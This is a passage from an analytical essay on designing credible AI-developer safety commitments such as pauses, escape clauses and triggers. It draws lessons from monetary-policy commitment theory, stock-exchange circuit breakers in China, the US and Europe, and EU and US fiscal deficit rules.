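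Suppose a pause usually costs a developer 20 but would cost it 100 in an emergency. If using the escape clause costs 50, the developer pauses in ordinary cases and uses the clause only in the emergency. If using the clause cost 10, the developer would always use it, and if it cost 150, the developer would never use it, even when pausing did more harm than good. Early-withdrawal penalties on bank deposits work similarly. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results of Amador and colleagues, showing that the best commitment can include a wasteful penalty of this kind.

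In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) explains that although governments are free to abolish the institutions they create, an audience that notices a breach can punish them for it. She compares a couple who exchange vows in church before their relatives with a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him. The couple in the restaurant can later disagree about what they promised.

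The choice of audience for a promise affects which breaches are punished. In Lohmann's account, voters notice when a government dismisses a central banker, but few know what a money-supply target is. Voters can punish severely, but millions of people cannot coordinate on a rule with many exceptions. Specialists can follow the details and excuse a justified departure, though they have less power. In AI, the public might notice if a company released a model it had promised to withhold, but only specialists would notice if it weakened a test. A developer could therefore make one simple public promise about releases and let outside experts monitor the testing rules.

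A penalty for breaking a promise does not guarantee a good result. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, considers a government that fixes its exchange rate and faces a political penalty if it devalues. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages to protect themselves. If the government keeps the rate fixed, the higher wages cause unemployment, so the expectation itself makes devaluation more tempting. Unemployment can stay high even if the government never devalues. The same penalty can lead to the best available outcome or to one far worse than a permanently fixed rate.

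Obstfeld adds that the penalty must fall on the person who decides. A loss that society as a whole bears won't by itself align the government's choice with the public interest, but a pay cut for the policymaker could. For an AI company, this favours a fine or a loss of executive pay over a general loss of public trust in AI safety promises, which would also harm its more careful competitors.

Another way to limit exits is to check the reasons for them. In Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, the bound party may act freely below a threshold or ask for an inspection, after which it may do whatever the facts justify. This is the best arrangement if inspections are cheap enough. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar structure in trade agreements, where governments set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap but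 can exceed it only after someone verifies the circumstances. A safety commitment could similarly require an AI developer to convince an outside panel before canceling a pause.

### Actions or outcomes

A commitment can penalise a company for what it does or for what happens as a result. Halac and Yared compare the two for a central bank in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (2022). A rule on actions might limit the bank's choice of interest rate, while a rule on outcomes might set an inflation target. A rule on outcomes lets the bank use what it knows, but the bank can miss the target through bad luck. Halac and Yared find that rules on outcomes are better if and only if the bank's information is precise enough, and that they become more attractive as the temptation to misbehave weakens. The best rule combines both, giving the bank more freedom over its actions if it meets the target.

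For AI developers, these results favour rules on actions, such as a list of security measures that must be in place before release. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they still predict dangerous abilities poorly and are strongly tempted to release. The outcome that matters most is a catastrophe, after which a penalty comes too late, so an outcome rule would need an earlier sign of failure, such as outside testers getting past the safeguards. A combined rule might let a company drop its most burdensome measures if testers repeatedly fail to get past the others.

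### Promises that depend on rivals

How much a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on what its competitors do. Suppose it loses 20 if it pauses and its main rival does too, 100 if it pauses and the rival carries on, and 50 if it breaks a promise. The developer would break an unconditional promise to pause whenever the rival carried on. If it promises to pause only if the rival does, it never loses more than 20 by keeping its word, which is less than the 50 it would lose by breaking it, so outsiders can believe the promise. But if the rival pauses in only 40% of cases, the promise requires nothing in the other 60%.

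Whether adding the condition loses any pauses depends on the penalty for breaking the promise. At a penalty of 50, it loses none, because the developer would have broken the unconditional promise anyway in the cases the condition exempts. At 120, the developer would always have kept the unconditional promise, so adding the condition loses 60% of the pauses. A company that replaces an unconditional promise with one that depends on its competitive position, as Anthropic did in February 2026, may therefore be giving up a great deal or almost nothing.

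Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to pause when the other does, both can keep their word forever without either pausing. As in Obstfeld's model, the outcome depends on expectations, which here determine whether both pause or neither does. A shared start date would help, as would a neutral body that announces when everyone's conditions hold.

Once a pause has begun, one company's exit can release the others from their commitments. Suppose five developers may all resume work if any one of them does, and each has an independent 5% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has resumed. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23%, and when it restarts, the other four have a genuine reason to follow. Requiring outside verification before anyone leaves would prevent many of these false alarms. The developers could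 also agree that one company's exit permits the others only to match its new work, rather than abandon every restriction. Both precautions would delay the remaining companies if a rival really has broken the agreement.

There is little theory on rules that several governments enforce on one another. Halac and Yared list the subject for future research, and the best design would depend on what punishments the group could impose together. An AI agreement would face another difficulty, because companies can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a tariff.

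### Automatic triggers and judgement

The credibility of an automatic trigger depends on how much the company would lose by changing it. Such a trigger seems more credible than one that leaves the decision to executives, because nobody has to choose a response that hurts the company when they are tempted to avoid it. But if the company can rewrite the rule, it faces the same temptation a step earlier, when it can suspend the trigger instead of declining to act on it.

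The argument is stronger when the company cannot easily stop the response. Lohmann's example is a general who destroys a bridge so that the army cannot retreat. A developer might come closer to this by signing a contract that requires its cloud provider to cut off computing power when an independent tester reports a certain result. Such a contract would also remove the chance to correct a bad test.

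How much that matters depends on how good the measure is. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and a test catches 90% of them. A pause does 30 units of harm to society, and releasing a dangerous model does 200. An automatic trigger pauses every model that fails the test. Executives with discretion recognise and dismiss every false alarm, but they also persuade themselves to skip 40% of the pauses that are needed.

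| Harmless models that fail the test | Average cost per model, automatic trigger | Average cost per model, executives decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 15.5 | 10.8 |

The automatic trigger is better as long as fewer than about 23% of harmless models fail the test. If the executives avoided 70% of the necessary pauses, that threshold would rise to about 40%. The example favors discretion, since in practice the executives would also misjudge some false alarms. Discretion is easier to justify when the test is poor, but harder when the executives are strongly tempted to avoid necessary pauses. Orphanides (1999) reaches a compatible result for monetary policy, finding that if discretion offers useful flexibility, adopting a rule is best only in some circumstances.

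Promises can still have value when their author has discretion to break them. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat credibility as a matter of degree, with a constant chance that a central bank will abandon its plan. Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016), in *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, estimate a similar model for the United States. They reject both full commitment and pure discretion, and find that the Federal Reserve occasionally revised its announced plans. However, a central bank makes decisions many times a year and can build a record. An AI developer may face the promise that is most expensive to keep only once, leaving outsiders no comparable decisions by which to judge it.

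A developer can also allow for judgement without leaving it to the people who want to release the model. The pause could begin automatically when a model fails a test, and an outside panel could cancel it after examining the evidence. The panel would need access to the model and enough expertise to recognise a false alarm, and its members should have nothing to gain from the release.

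## Evidence from trading halts

Stock exchanges have halted trading thousands of times under automatic rules, so their records are the best available test of whether people rush as a threshold approaches. Traders rushed in some markets, while trading slowed in others. The length of the halt seems to explain part of the difference, and researchers' methods explain more of it.

### How the rules work

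American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a single day the previous October. Under the current rules, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin at or after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

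The exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at these numbers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the changes. The 1988 rule stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12% but became a smaller percentage as the index rose. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in January 1997, or about 5.4%, but by October 350 points was only 4.5%. In 1998 they switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7%.

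Separate rules cover single stocks. An American stock has a permitted range around its average price over the previous five minutes (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*). The range is 5% either way for some stocks and wider for others. If the quoted price stays outside that range for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

Many European exchanges use volatility interruptions, which replace continuous trading with a short auction. Suppose a share last traded at €100 and may move at most 3% from one trade to the next. An order that would trade at €96 starts an auction. For a few minutes traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then carries out trades at the single price at which the most shares can trade. If that price is still too far from the last traded price, many exchanges extend the auction. Most also apply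 a wider range around an earlier reference price, such as the last auction price, to catch a slide made up of small steps.

In London, the auction lasts five minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds. *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018) says the random ending removes the incentive to enter misleading orders just before the auction closes.

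### China, January 2016

China's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index was down 5% at 1:12 pm on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and in less than seven minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that trading volume in those minutes was the highest of the day, as investors rushed to sell before the second threshold stopped them.

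On Thursday 7 January, the fall reached 5% at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the market opened. It reached 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day.

The regulator suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that the regulator said the rule had amplified volatility. It also notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer alone. Testing the proposed thresholds against recent prices would have shown that they were likely to be triggered often.

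### The United States, March 2020

The American 7% threshold first fired in March 2020, when it halted trading four times in eight trading days as the coronavirus spread. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it came within one percentage point of it on 16 March. The table compares these halts with China's and with the only earlier use of the American rule, in October 1997.

| Date | First threshold reached | Next threshold | First halt | After trading resumed |
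|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 2:36 pm, down 4.5% | About 7%, which closed the market if reached in the last hour | 30 minutes | Reached the next threshold in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 1:12 pm, down 5% | 7%, which closed the market | 15 minutes | Reached the next threshold in under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 9:42 am, down 5% | 7%, which closed the market | 15 minutes | Reached the next threshold in about 1 minute |
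| US, 9 March 2020 | 9:34 am, down 7% | 13%, another 15-minute halt | 15 minutes | Fell as low as 8.0%, closed down 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 9:35 am, down 7% | 13%, another 15-minute halt | 15 minutes | Fell as low as 9.6%, closed down 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 9:30 am, down 7% | 13%, another 15-minute halt | 15 minutes | Fell as low as 12.2%, closed down 12% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 12:56 pm, down 7% | 13%, another 15-minute halt | 15 minutes | Fell as low as 9.8%, closed down 5.2% |

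The first halt was equally long in China and in the United States in 2020. The larger difference was how much further prices could fall once trading resumed. The Chinese market would close for the day if it fell another two percentage points. The American market had to fall another six points to trigger a second short halt, and 13 points beyond the first halt to close. If the American rule had closed the market two points beyond the first halt, at 9%, the market would have closed on three of the four days, even if nobody had sold early.

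In October 1997 the two thresholds were less than three percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market. The MWCB Working Group reports a widespread view afterwards that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of closure may have added to the selling.

Thursday's closure in China was also longer than Monday's, removing about three and a half hours of trading rather than about an hour and a half. The models of the magnet effect predict more early selling when the halt will be longer, which fits Thursday's faster collapse. But by then investors had also seen what happened on Monday, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

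The American reopenings were orderly, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Part of the process was less automatic than the rule suggests, because staff at the Chicago exchange that trades share-index futures manually halted trading after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and a total of about 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays over the four days.

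#### Did American investors rush?

The Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about 20%. Its main reason was that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels largely unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence, because selling in anticipation of a halt would have happened before the index reached 7%.

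Traders also had little time to rush to trade before a halt. On three of the four days, share-index futures had already hit a 5% limit overnight, and the market fell 7% within six minutes of opening. On 16 March the fall took one second. On the fourth day, 18 March, the index approached the threshold over about two hours.

In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a commentary published by MIT, Kodres took the opposite view, partly because prices appeared to fall faster as the decline neared 7%. But prices also fall faster when the news is getting worse, and Kodres acknowledged that it is hard to work out what would have happened without the rule.

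Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found in detailed trading data that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Afterwards, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. The federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result, but its finding about behaviour before the halts is more direct evidence than the Working Group's.

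*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports less favorable results for the same four days: prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. A halt may therefore bring buyers back while making the first few minutes of trading less stable.

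### What larger studies found

#### Before a halt

The strongest evidence of a magnet effect under a market-wide rule comes from China. Jian and colleagues analysed second-by-second prices of share-index futures on the four days the rule was in force. They also examined a period when the rule was not in force but the index moved far enough to have triggered it.

As the index approached a threshold, the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility barely changed, but sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. More investors wanted to trade immediately, but offers to trade with them did not increase. In the period without the rule, being close to the same level had no significant effect on jumps. Four days is a small sample, but the comparison makes it less likely that the falling market alone caused the jumps. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that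 the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) studied traders' behaviour on the New York Stock Exchange around the October 1997 halts. Jian and colleagues describe the results as consistent with a magnet effect. Guillaumie and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the halts did not calm the market, and that fewer offers to buy and sell were standing the next day because traders did not renew expired orders.

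Short halts in single stocks, by contrast, do not appear to make traders rush to trade before the price reaches its limit. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two large European exchanges. As the price neared its limit, traders gradually became less aggressive, trading activity and volatility gradually declined, and falling prices even began to recover. The result was the same whether or not the exchange had disclosed its limits.

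Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 1,513 five-minute pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with large price moves in the same stocks before the pause rule existed. Some traders began to trade against the price movement before a pause started, instead of rushing to sell, apparently because the coming pause protected them from a further fall. Yet volatility and trading volume were higher before the pause than they would have been without the rule, and stayed higher for up to 30 minutes afterwards.

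American regulators extended the single-stock rule to different groups of stocks at different times. Brogaard and Roshak, whose work Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, used this staggered rollout to study the rule and found no magnet effect. Extreme price moves became less frequent and less severe because well-informed traders held back some orders to avoid setting off a halt.

Older studies of Asian markets more often found that people rushed to trade before a limit was reached. Many of these markets used price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price, typically until the next day. In Taiwan, prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. In India, trading sped up only near the lower limit. A Korean study also found this rush, known as the magnet effect.

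#### After a halt

Guillaumie and colleagues, writing for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, collected data on 8,896 halts on European trading venues between April and December 2016. Prices were usually less volatile in the 10 minutes after a halt than in the 10 minutes before, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which made trading more expensive for investors.

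To keep the comparison clean, they dropped halts that came close together or near the start or end of the day, which left 4,250. They acknowledge that the repeated halts were the clearest cases of market stress, so the main result mostly describes ordinary days.

Brugler and colleagues, in a Bank of England staff paper, tested whether halting trading in one stock makes others more volatile. They compared 169 halts in London in July and August 2011 with 135 near misses, in which a stock came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it for at least 15 minutes. Other stocks were less volatile after a halt than after a near miss, by about half a standard deviation. The result was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it comes from a period without the most severe kind of market-wide stress. By contrast, some commentators thought overnight halts in American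 futures in August 2015 had made the opening of the stock market more chaotic.

### Why the findings conflict

Nobody can observe the same market on the same day without the halt, and each substitute for that missing comparison has its own bias.

Comparing the minutes before and after a halt overstates how much halts calm prices, because halts begin when prices are moving unusually fast. If a stock normally moves 1% in 10 minutes and has just moved 5%, the next 10 minutes will probably be calmer even without a halt. This could explain some of the calm in the European data.

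Comparing halts with near misses can make halts look more harmful than they are. In a market with no circuit breaker, 200 stocks might each fall 9.5%, after which half go on to fall a total of more than 10% and half recover. If a researcher labels the first group "halted" and the second "near misses", halts will seem to have caused the larger losses, even though no trading was halted.

Brugler and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They invented a 7% limit for London stocks, whose actual limits were 10% or wider. Although trading had not stopped at 7%, stocks that crossed the imaginary limit were then more volatile, traded more often and were more likely to keep moving in the same direction than stocks that had turned back just short of it. Their main study therefore measures the effect on other stocks, which the sorting does not distort as directly.

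The studies that compare trading with a period or a group of stocks without the rule, such as those of Hautsch and Horvath, Brogaard and Roshak, and Jian and colleagues, avoid the worst of both problems. They still disagree, partly because they test for different effects. If a magnet effect means more selling in the same direction, the Nasdaq data show the reverse and the Chinese data show no change. If it means higher volatility, it occurred on Nasdaq but not in China. If it means more sudden jumps, it occurred in China. A researcher who had tested only for trend and volatility in China would have reported no magnet effect during the best-known failure of a circuit breaker.

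The length of the halt probably also matters. Evidence of a rush is strongest where investors risked losing the rest of the trading day, as in China, in New York in 1997 and under some Asian price limits. It is weakest for European interruptions, which usually last a few minutes. This matches the theory, since a trader loses little by waiting five minutes. The pattern is not proof, because the markets also differ in their investors, technology and period, and Nasdaq's five-minute pauses still raised volatility beforehand.

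### Published and hidden thresholds

If people rush because they know where the threshold is, an exchange could try hiding it. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Circuit Breakers*, surveyed 44 trading venues worldwide in 2016. Of the 38 that used circuit breakers, about 92% published their thresholds and how they set them. Three withheld some details, mainly because they worried that traders who knew the exact limits would deliberately trigger an interruption to stop continuous trading. Germany's Deutsche Börse was among the venues that did not publish their limits.

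Guillaumie and colleagues found more secrecy in a separate review of European rulebooks, with only about half of the EU venues they examined disclosing their thresholds. They argue that disclosure can encourage early selling, as it may have done in China, but that uncertainty about a halt can discourage people from offering to trade. They found no clear evidence on which effect is larger.

Clapham's comparison of disclosed and undisclosed limits found no rush to trade before a halt, which suggests that secrecy does little to prevent one, at least when the halt is short. The case for hiding thresholds then depends on how often traders would trigger them deliberately. Exchanges in the survey were concerned about this, but the survey did not measure how often it happens. In 11 of the 17 volatility interruptions in the survey, the auction ended at a random time, which makes it harder to manipulate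 without hiding when it will begin.

European policy is moving towards common rules on disclosure. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) includes draft standards for circuit breakers. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, these standards would require venues to have a mechanism that can halt or constrain trading, and would also set principles for choosing its thresholds and specify what the public should be told.

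A regulator can still inspect an exchange that keeps its limit secret, and everyone sees when trading halts. An AI company with a secret threshold might face neither check. It could instead publish the threshold and withhold only the test questions, provided that an independent tester had them. Withholding the questions would make it harder to train a model for the test, and the tester could still check the result.

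### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI commitments is that the threshold for a much more severe response should not be close to the first threshold. After the first halt in China, investors knew that a much more severe response was close. An AI policy could create the same problem if it required better security at one test score and a stop to all releases at a slightly higher one. A developer that crossed the first threshold would have a strong reason to release whatever it could before the next test. Wider spacing between the thresholds, or a second response only slightly stronger than the first, would reduce that incentive.

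Designers can also check how often a proposed threshold would have been crossed in the past. This check would have revealed the weakness of China's rule in advance. An AI company could apply a new threshold to the test results of its last several models. If all of them would have crossed it, the company would either have to respond continually or, more likely, face pressure to abandon the rule.

The points-based American thresholds show that a fixed threshold can become stricter or looser in effect without anyone changing the rule. The exchanges corrected this by tying the threshold to the quantity they cared about, the percentage fall, and recalculating it every day. A limit on training compute similarly loosens over time, because better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computation. AI companies have no equally simple adjustment, but they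 can set a date for reviewing each threshold.

American exchanges also test the market-wide halt four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways after a full-day closure, which they fixed in 2020. An AI company could similarly practise withdrawing a model to find out how long that takes and which customers depend on the model.

The reassuring results are harder to apply to AI pauses, because most come from halts of a few minutes. An open-ended AI pause is closer to China's full-day closure than to a volatility interruption, and the evidence on long closures is less favourable and comes from far fewer events. A fixed end date would make an AI pause more like a trading halt, but releasing a dangerous model too early may be irreversible, whereas reopening a stock market too early does limited damage.

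Competition also differs between trading halts and AI pauses. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) found that traders did not move to other venues during a halt, even when those venues stayed open. Exchanges had once feared that they would. Guillaumie and colleagues saw the same pattern and called it a "hidden" circuit breaker, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a price. By contrast, rival AI developers can continue their work without a paused company's results, and that company's customers can switch to the rivals' models.

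The greatest difference between trading halts and AI safety commitments is that an AI company may operate its own trigger, while the investors who lose from a trading halt have no say in whether it begins. The Working Group even rejected using a single traded product in place of the index, because a temporary imbalance of orders could move the product's price. Trading halts therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people behave when they can't stop the response, but very little about whether a company would start one against its own interests.

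## Evidence from deficit limits and automatic recession spending

A government that has promised to limit its deficit has a good deal of influence over its reported deficit, whereas investors cannot stop a trading halt. The government sets taxes and spending, decides how to record unusual transactions, and forecasts its own revenue, so its position resembles that of an AI company that tests its own models. Governments also use triggers to release aid in a recession, but the statisticians who produce those numbers gain nothing by distorting them. Aid triggers have still gone wrong, which helps separate the problems caused by self-interest from those caused by the formula itself.

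### Europe's 3% limit

Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, EU countries promised to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP and their debts below 60%. The other governments can fine a euro member that fails to correct its deficit during the EU's procedure. Compliance has been poor. In 2008, just before the financial crisis, only 11 of the 27 members met the treaty's limits.

A rule can still restrain governments that break it if they would otherwise have borrowed more. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, estimated the limit's effect on reported deficits between 1970 and 2017. Countries that adopted the rule already differed from those that did not, so they gave extra weight to years in which a country without the rule looked most like one about to adopt it, such as Luxembourg in 1989 and Slovakia in 2002.

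The study found that the rule drew about 20% of observations into a band that runs from a deficit of 4.3% of GDP to a surplus of 3.3%. Of these, 86% would otherwise have been larger deficits, and the rest larger surpluses. The worst deficits improved by about 3.1% of GDP. The largest surpluses shrank by about 1.2%, perhaps because a government well inside the limit finds it harder to refuse requests for money.

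This is a much looser pattern than the bunching that tax researchers find. The band is more than seven percentage points wide and includes governments clearly over the limit. A finance ministry that reported a 3.4% deficit as 2.9% would have been inside the band either way. The study is therefore good evidence that reported deficits became less extreme, but it reveals little about whether governments understated deficits to get just under the limit.

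Caselli and Wingender estimate that the deficit limit improved budget balances by an average of 1.5% of GDP. Most of that figure depends on their reweighting, since the unadjusted average deficit was 2.7% with the limit and 3% without it. Several countries adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so its effect is hard to separate from that of membership.

Franchino (2021) found that euro governments under EU inspection while drafting their budgets cut their deficits by 0.46% of GDP on average, even though the procedure had never led to sanctions. Inspection may therefore have some effect even without sanctions, at least among governments that have to keep dealing with one another.

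The EU has been more willing to punish countries for reporting false figures than for running large deficits. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts.

### Debt that grew by more than the deficit

Both studies measure reported deficits. A government can lower its reported deficit without borrowing less, but the borrowing still appears in its debt.

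In principle, a government that spends €35 billion more than it collects adds €35 billion to its debt. In practice the two figures differ, and the difference has a name:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

Suppose a country's GDP is €1,000 billion and its government runs a deficit of €35 billion, or 3.5% of GDP. The government records €7 billion of its subsidy to a loss-making state railway as an investment in the company's shares. EU accounting rules leave such investments out of the deficit if the government expects a market return. The reported deficit falls to €28 billion, or 2.8%, but the debt still rises by €35 billion. The €7 billion difference is called the stock-flow adjustment. A subsidy that only covers recurring losses should count towards the deficit, but statisticians find it hard to check whether a government really expects a market return.

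*What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) compared deficits with changes in debt for the 15 countries then in the EU. The average adjustment between the two was 1.56% of GDP a year from 1981 to 2003. Adjustments made honestly should roughly cancel out over time, but these mostly went in the same direction. By 2003, debt exceeded the level implied by past deficits by 43% of GDP in Greece, 15% in Germany and 14% in Austria.

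A large gap does not prove that a government was hiding anything. The largest, 64% of GDP, was in Finland, which had used its surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. Part of Germany's gap came from 1995, when the federal government took over the debts of the agency that had owned East German industry. That case was not purely technical, because Germany's statistical office wanted to count the debts in the deficit, but the finance minister objected and the EU's statistics agency sided with the minister.

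The stronger evidence is that the correlation between stock-flow adjustments and deficits changed when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact gave the deficit limit more force in 1998. The correlation was close to zero before then (−0.03) but was −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, so governments with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. Accounting errors could produce some negative correlation, since any euro wrongly left out of the deficit shows up in the adjustment, but such errors also happened before 1998, so they don't easily explain the change.

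Von Hagen and Wolff also found the pattern among governments for which the limit mattered. They divided governments running deficits into those whose debt was likely to grow by more than 3% of GDP and the rest. In the first group, each additional euro of adjustment after 1998 was associated with a reported deficit about 62 cents lower. They found no significant relationship in the second. The trade-off was closest, at nearly one for one, in the part of the deficit that rises and falls with the economy. This fits the shading model, because a government in a recession loses more by making real cuts.

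Von Hagen and Wolff also found signs of real restraint. In some of their estimates, a government that made no such adjustments added about 4.5% of GDP to its debt each year before 1998, and almost three percentage points less afterwards. They had no comparison group outside the EU, so the strong economy of the late 1990s may explain part of the fall. The most likely reading of all three studies is that the limit reduced borrowing, but by less than the official deficits suggest.

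### How Europe has used its escape clauses

Governments can also exceed the limits openly. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the EU first activated its general escape clause, which let every member depart from its normal budget path. The clause set no numerical limit on the extra borrowing. The EU kept it in force until the end of 2023, and the reasons for keeping it came to include the war in Ukraine and high energy prices.

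In 2024 the EU adopted new fiscal rules and opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. A year later it used a different clause, which applies to one country at a time, to allow more defence spending. A government that requests this exemption may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028 to cover the increase. By the end of 2025, 16 of the 27 members had obtained it, including Germany and Poland but not France, Italy or Spain. The 2026 budgets were therefore the first that many governments planned with the exemption already in place.

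The defence clause is better designed than the pandemic clause in that it specifies a purpose, a maximum and an end date. But it also gives governments a new incentive to misclassify spending, for example by describing a road or a port as military. The governments that approve each exemption may want one themselves, which gives them a reason to be lenient. In the theory of escape clauses, a penalty discourages unnecessary use, but neither of these clauses has much of one.

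### Automatic cuts based on a projection

A deficit is known only after the year has ended, when cuts come too late. The United States tried to solve this by basing cuts on projected deficits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act as deficits grew, as part of a bill to raise the federal debt limit. The Act set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If the projected deficit for the coming year exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts across many programmes would close the gap. In 1987 Congress relaxed the targets and postponed a balanced budget to 1993.

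| Fiscal year | Target in the 1985 law | Target after the 1987 revision | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | – | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |

The actual deficit exceeded the target every year. Yet the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* notes that the only significant automatic cuts before 2013 came in 1986. The cuts depended on the deficit that officials projected shortly before or at the start of the fiscal year. If the deficit turned out larger, the law required no further action.

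The choice of forecaster made this worse. The original law gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official removable by Congress could not order the executive to make cuts. Congress then gave the job to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, so an administration that would rather not cut its own programmes controlled the trigger.

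Research by Alan Auerbach, cited in Frankel's (2011) *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that that office tended to overestimate revenue between 1986 and 1993 and to underestimate it from 1993 to 1999. The period of overestimates matches the period of the law only loosely, because the overestimates continued after the original targets had ended and a recession began in 1990. Auerbach had also found overly optimistic forecasts in the decade before 1993, part of which came before the law.

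Payment dates were easier to manipulate than revenue. Congress moved a military payday across the boundary between two fiscal years. If a payment due on 1 October goes out in the last days of September, it falls in a year that has already passed its check, so the coming year's spending looks lower even though the government saves nothing. Bills can also be delayed. Paying medical claims ten days later pushes about ten days' worth of claims into the next year. The 1987 revision, as Budget Counsel reproduces it, has a special provision on administrative changes to how quickly Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays its claims. Lawmakers evidently knew about the trick by then, but that provision doesn't cover paydays.

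By the autumn of 1990, the projected deficit was so large that the law would have required about $85 billion of cuts. Congress changed the law instead. The conference report on the new law, as published by Budget Counsel (2018), describes annual caps on the spending that Congress approves each year, with automatic cuts in any category that exceeded its cap. The new law also allowed adjustments to the deficit targets when economic estimates changed. Congress was now responsible mainly for its own spending decisions and much less for the state of the economy.

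In 2011 Congress set a trigger that needed no forecast. Automatic spending cuts would begin if a special committee failed to produce a plan to reduce the deficit. The committee failed, and because nobody could dispute that, the trigger was hard to evade, but Congress still softened the response. The cuts took effect in March 2013, after Congress had postponed them by two months, and later Congresses repeatedly raised the spending limits that the same law had set.

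### How biased official forecasts are

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings is a single case, but Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the actual outcomes. Frankel and Schreger (2013) then studied 17 European countries in more detail in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*. The table shows how over-optimistic the average forecast was.

| Forecast horizon | Budget balance, 33 countries (Frankel) | Economic growth, 33 countries (Frankel) | Budget balance, 17 European countries (Frankel and Schreger) |
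|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points | 0.5% of GDP |
| 2 years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points | 1.3% of GDP |
| 3 years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points | 2.4% of GDP |

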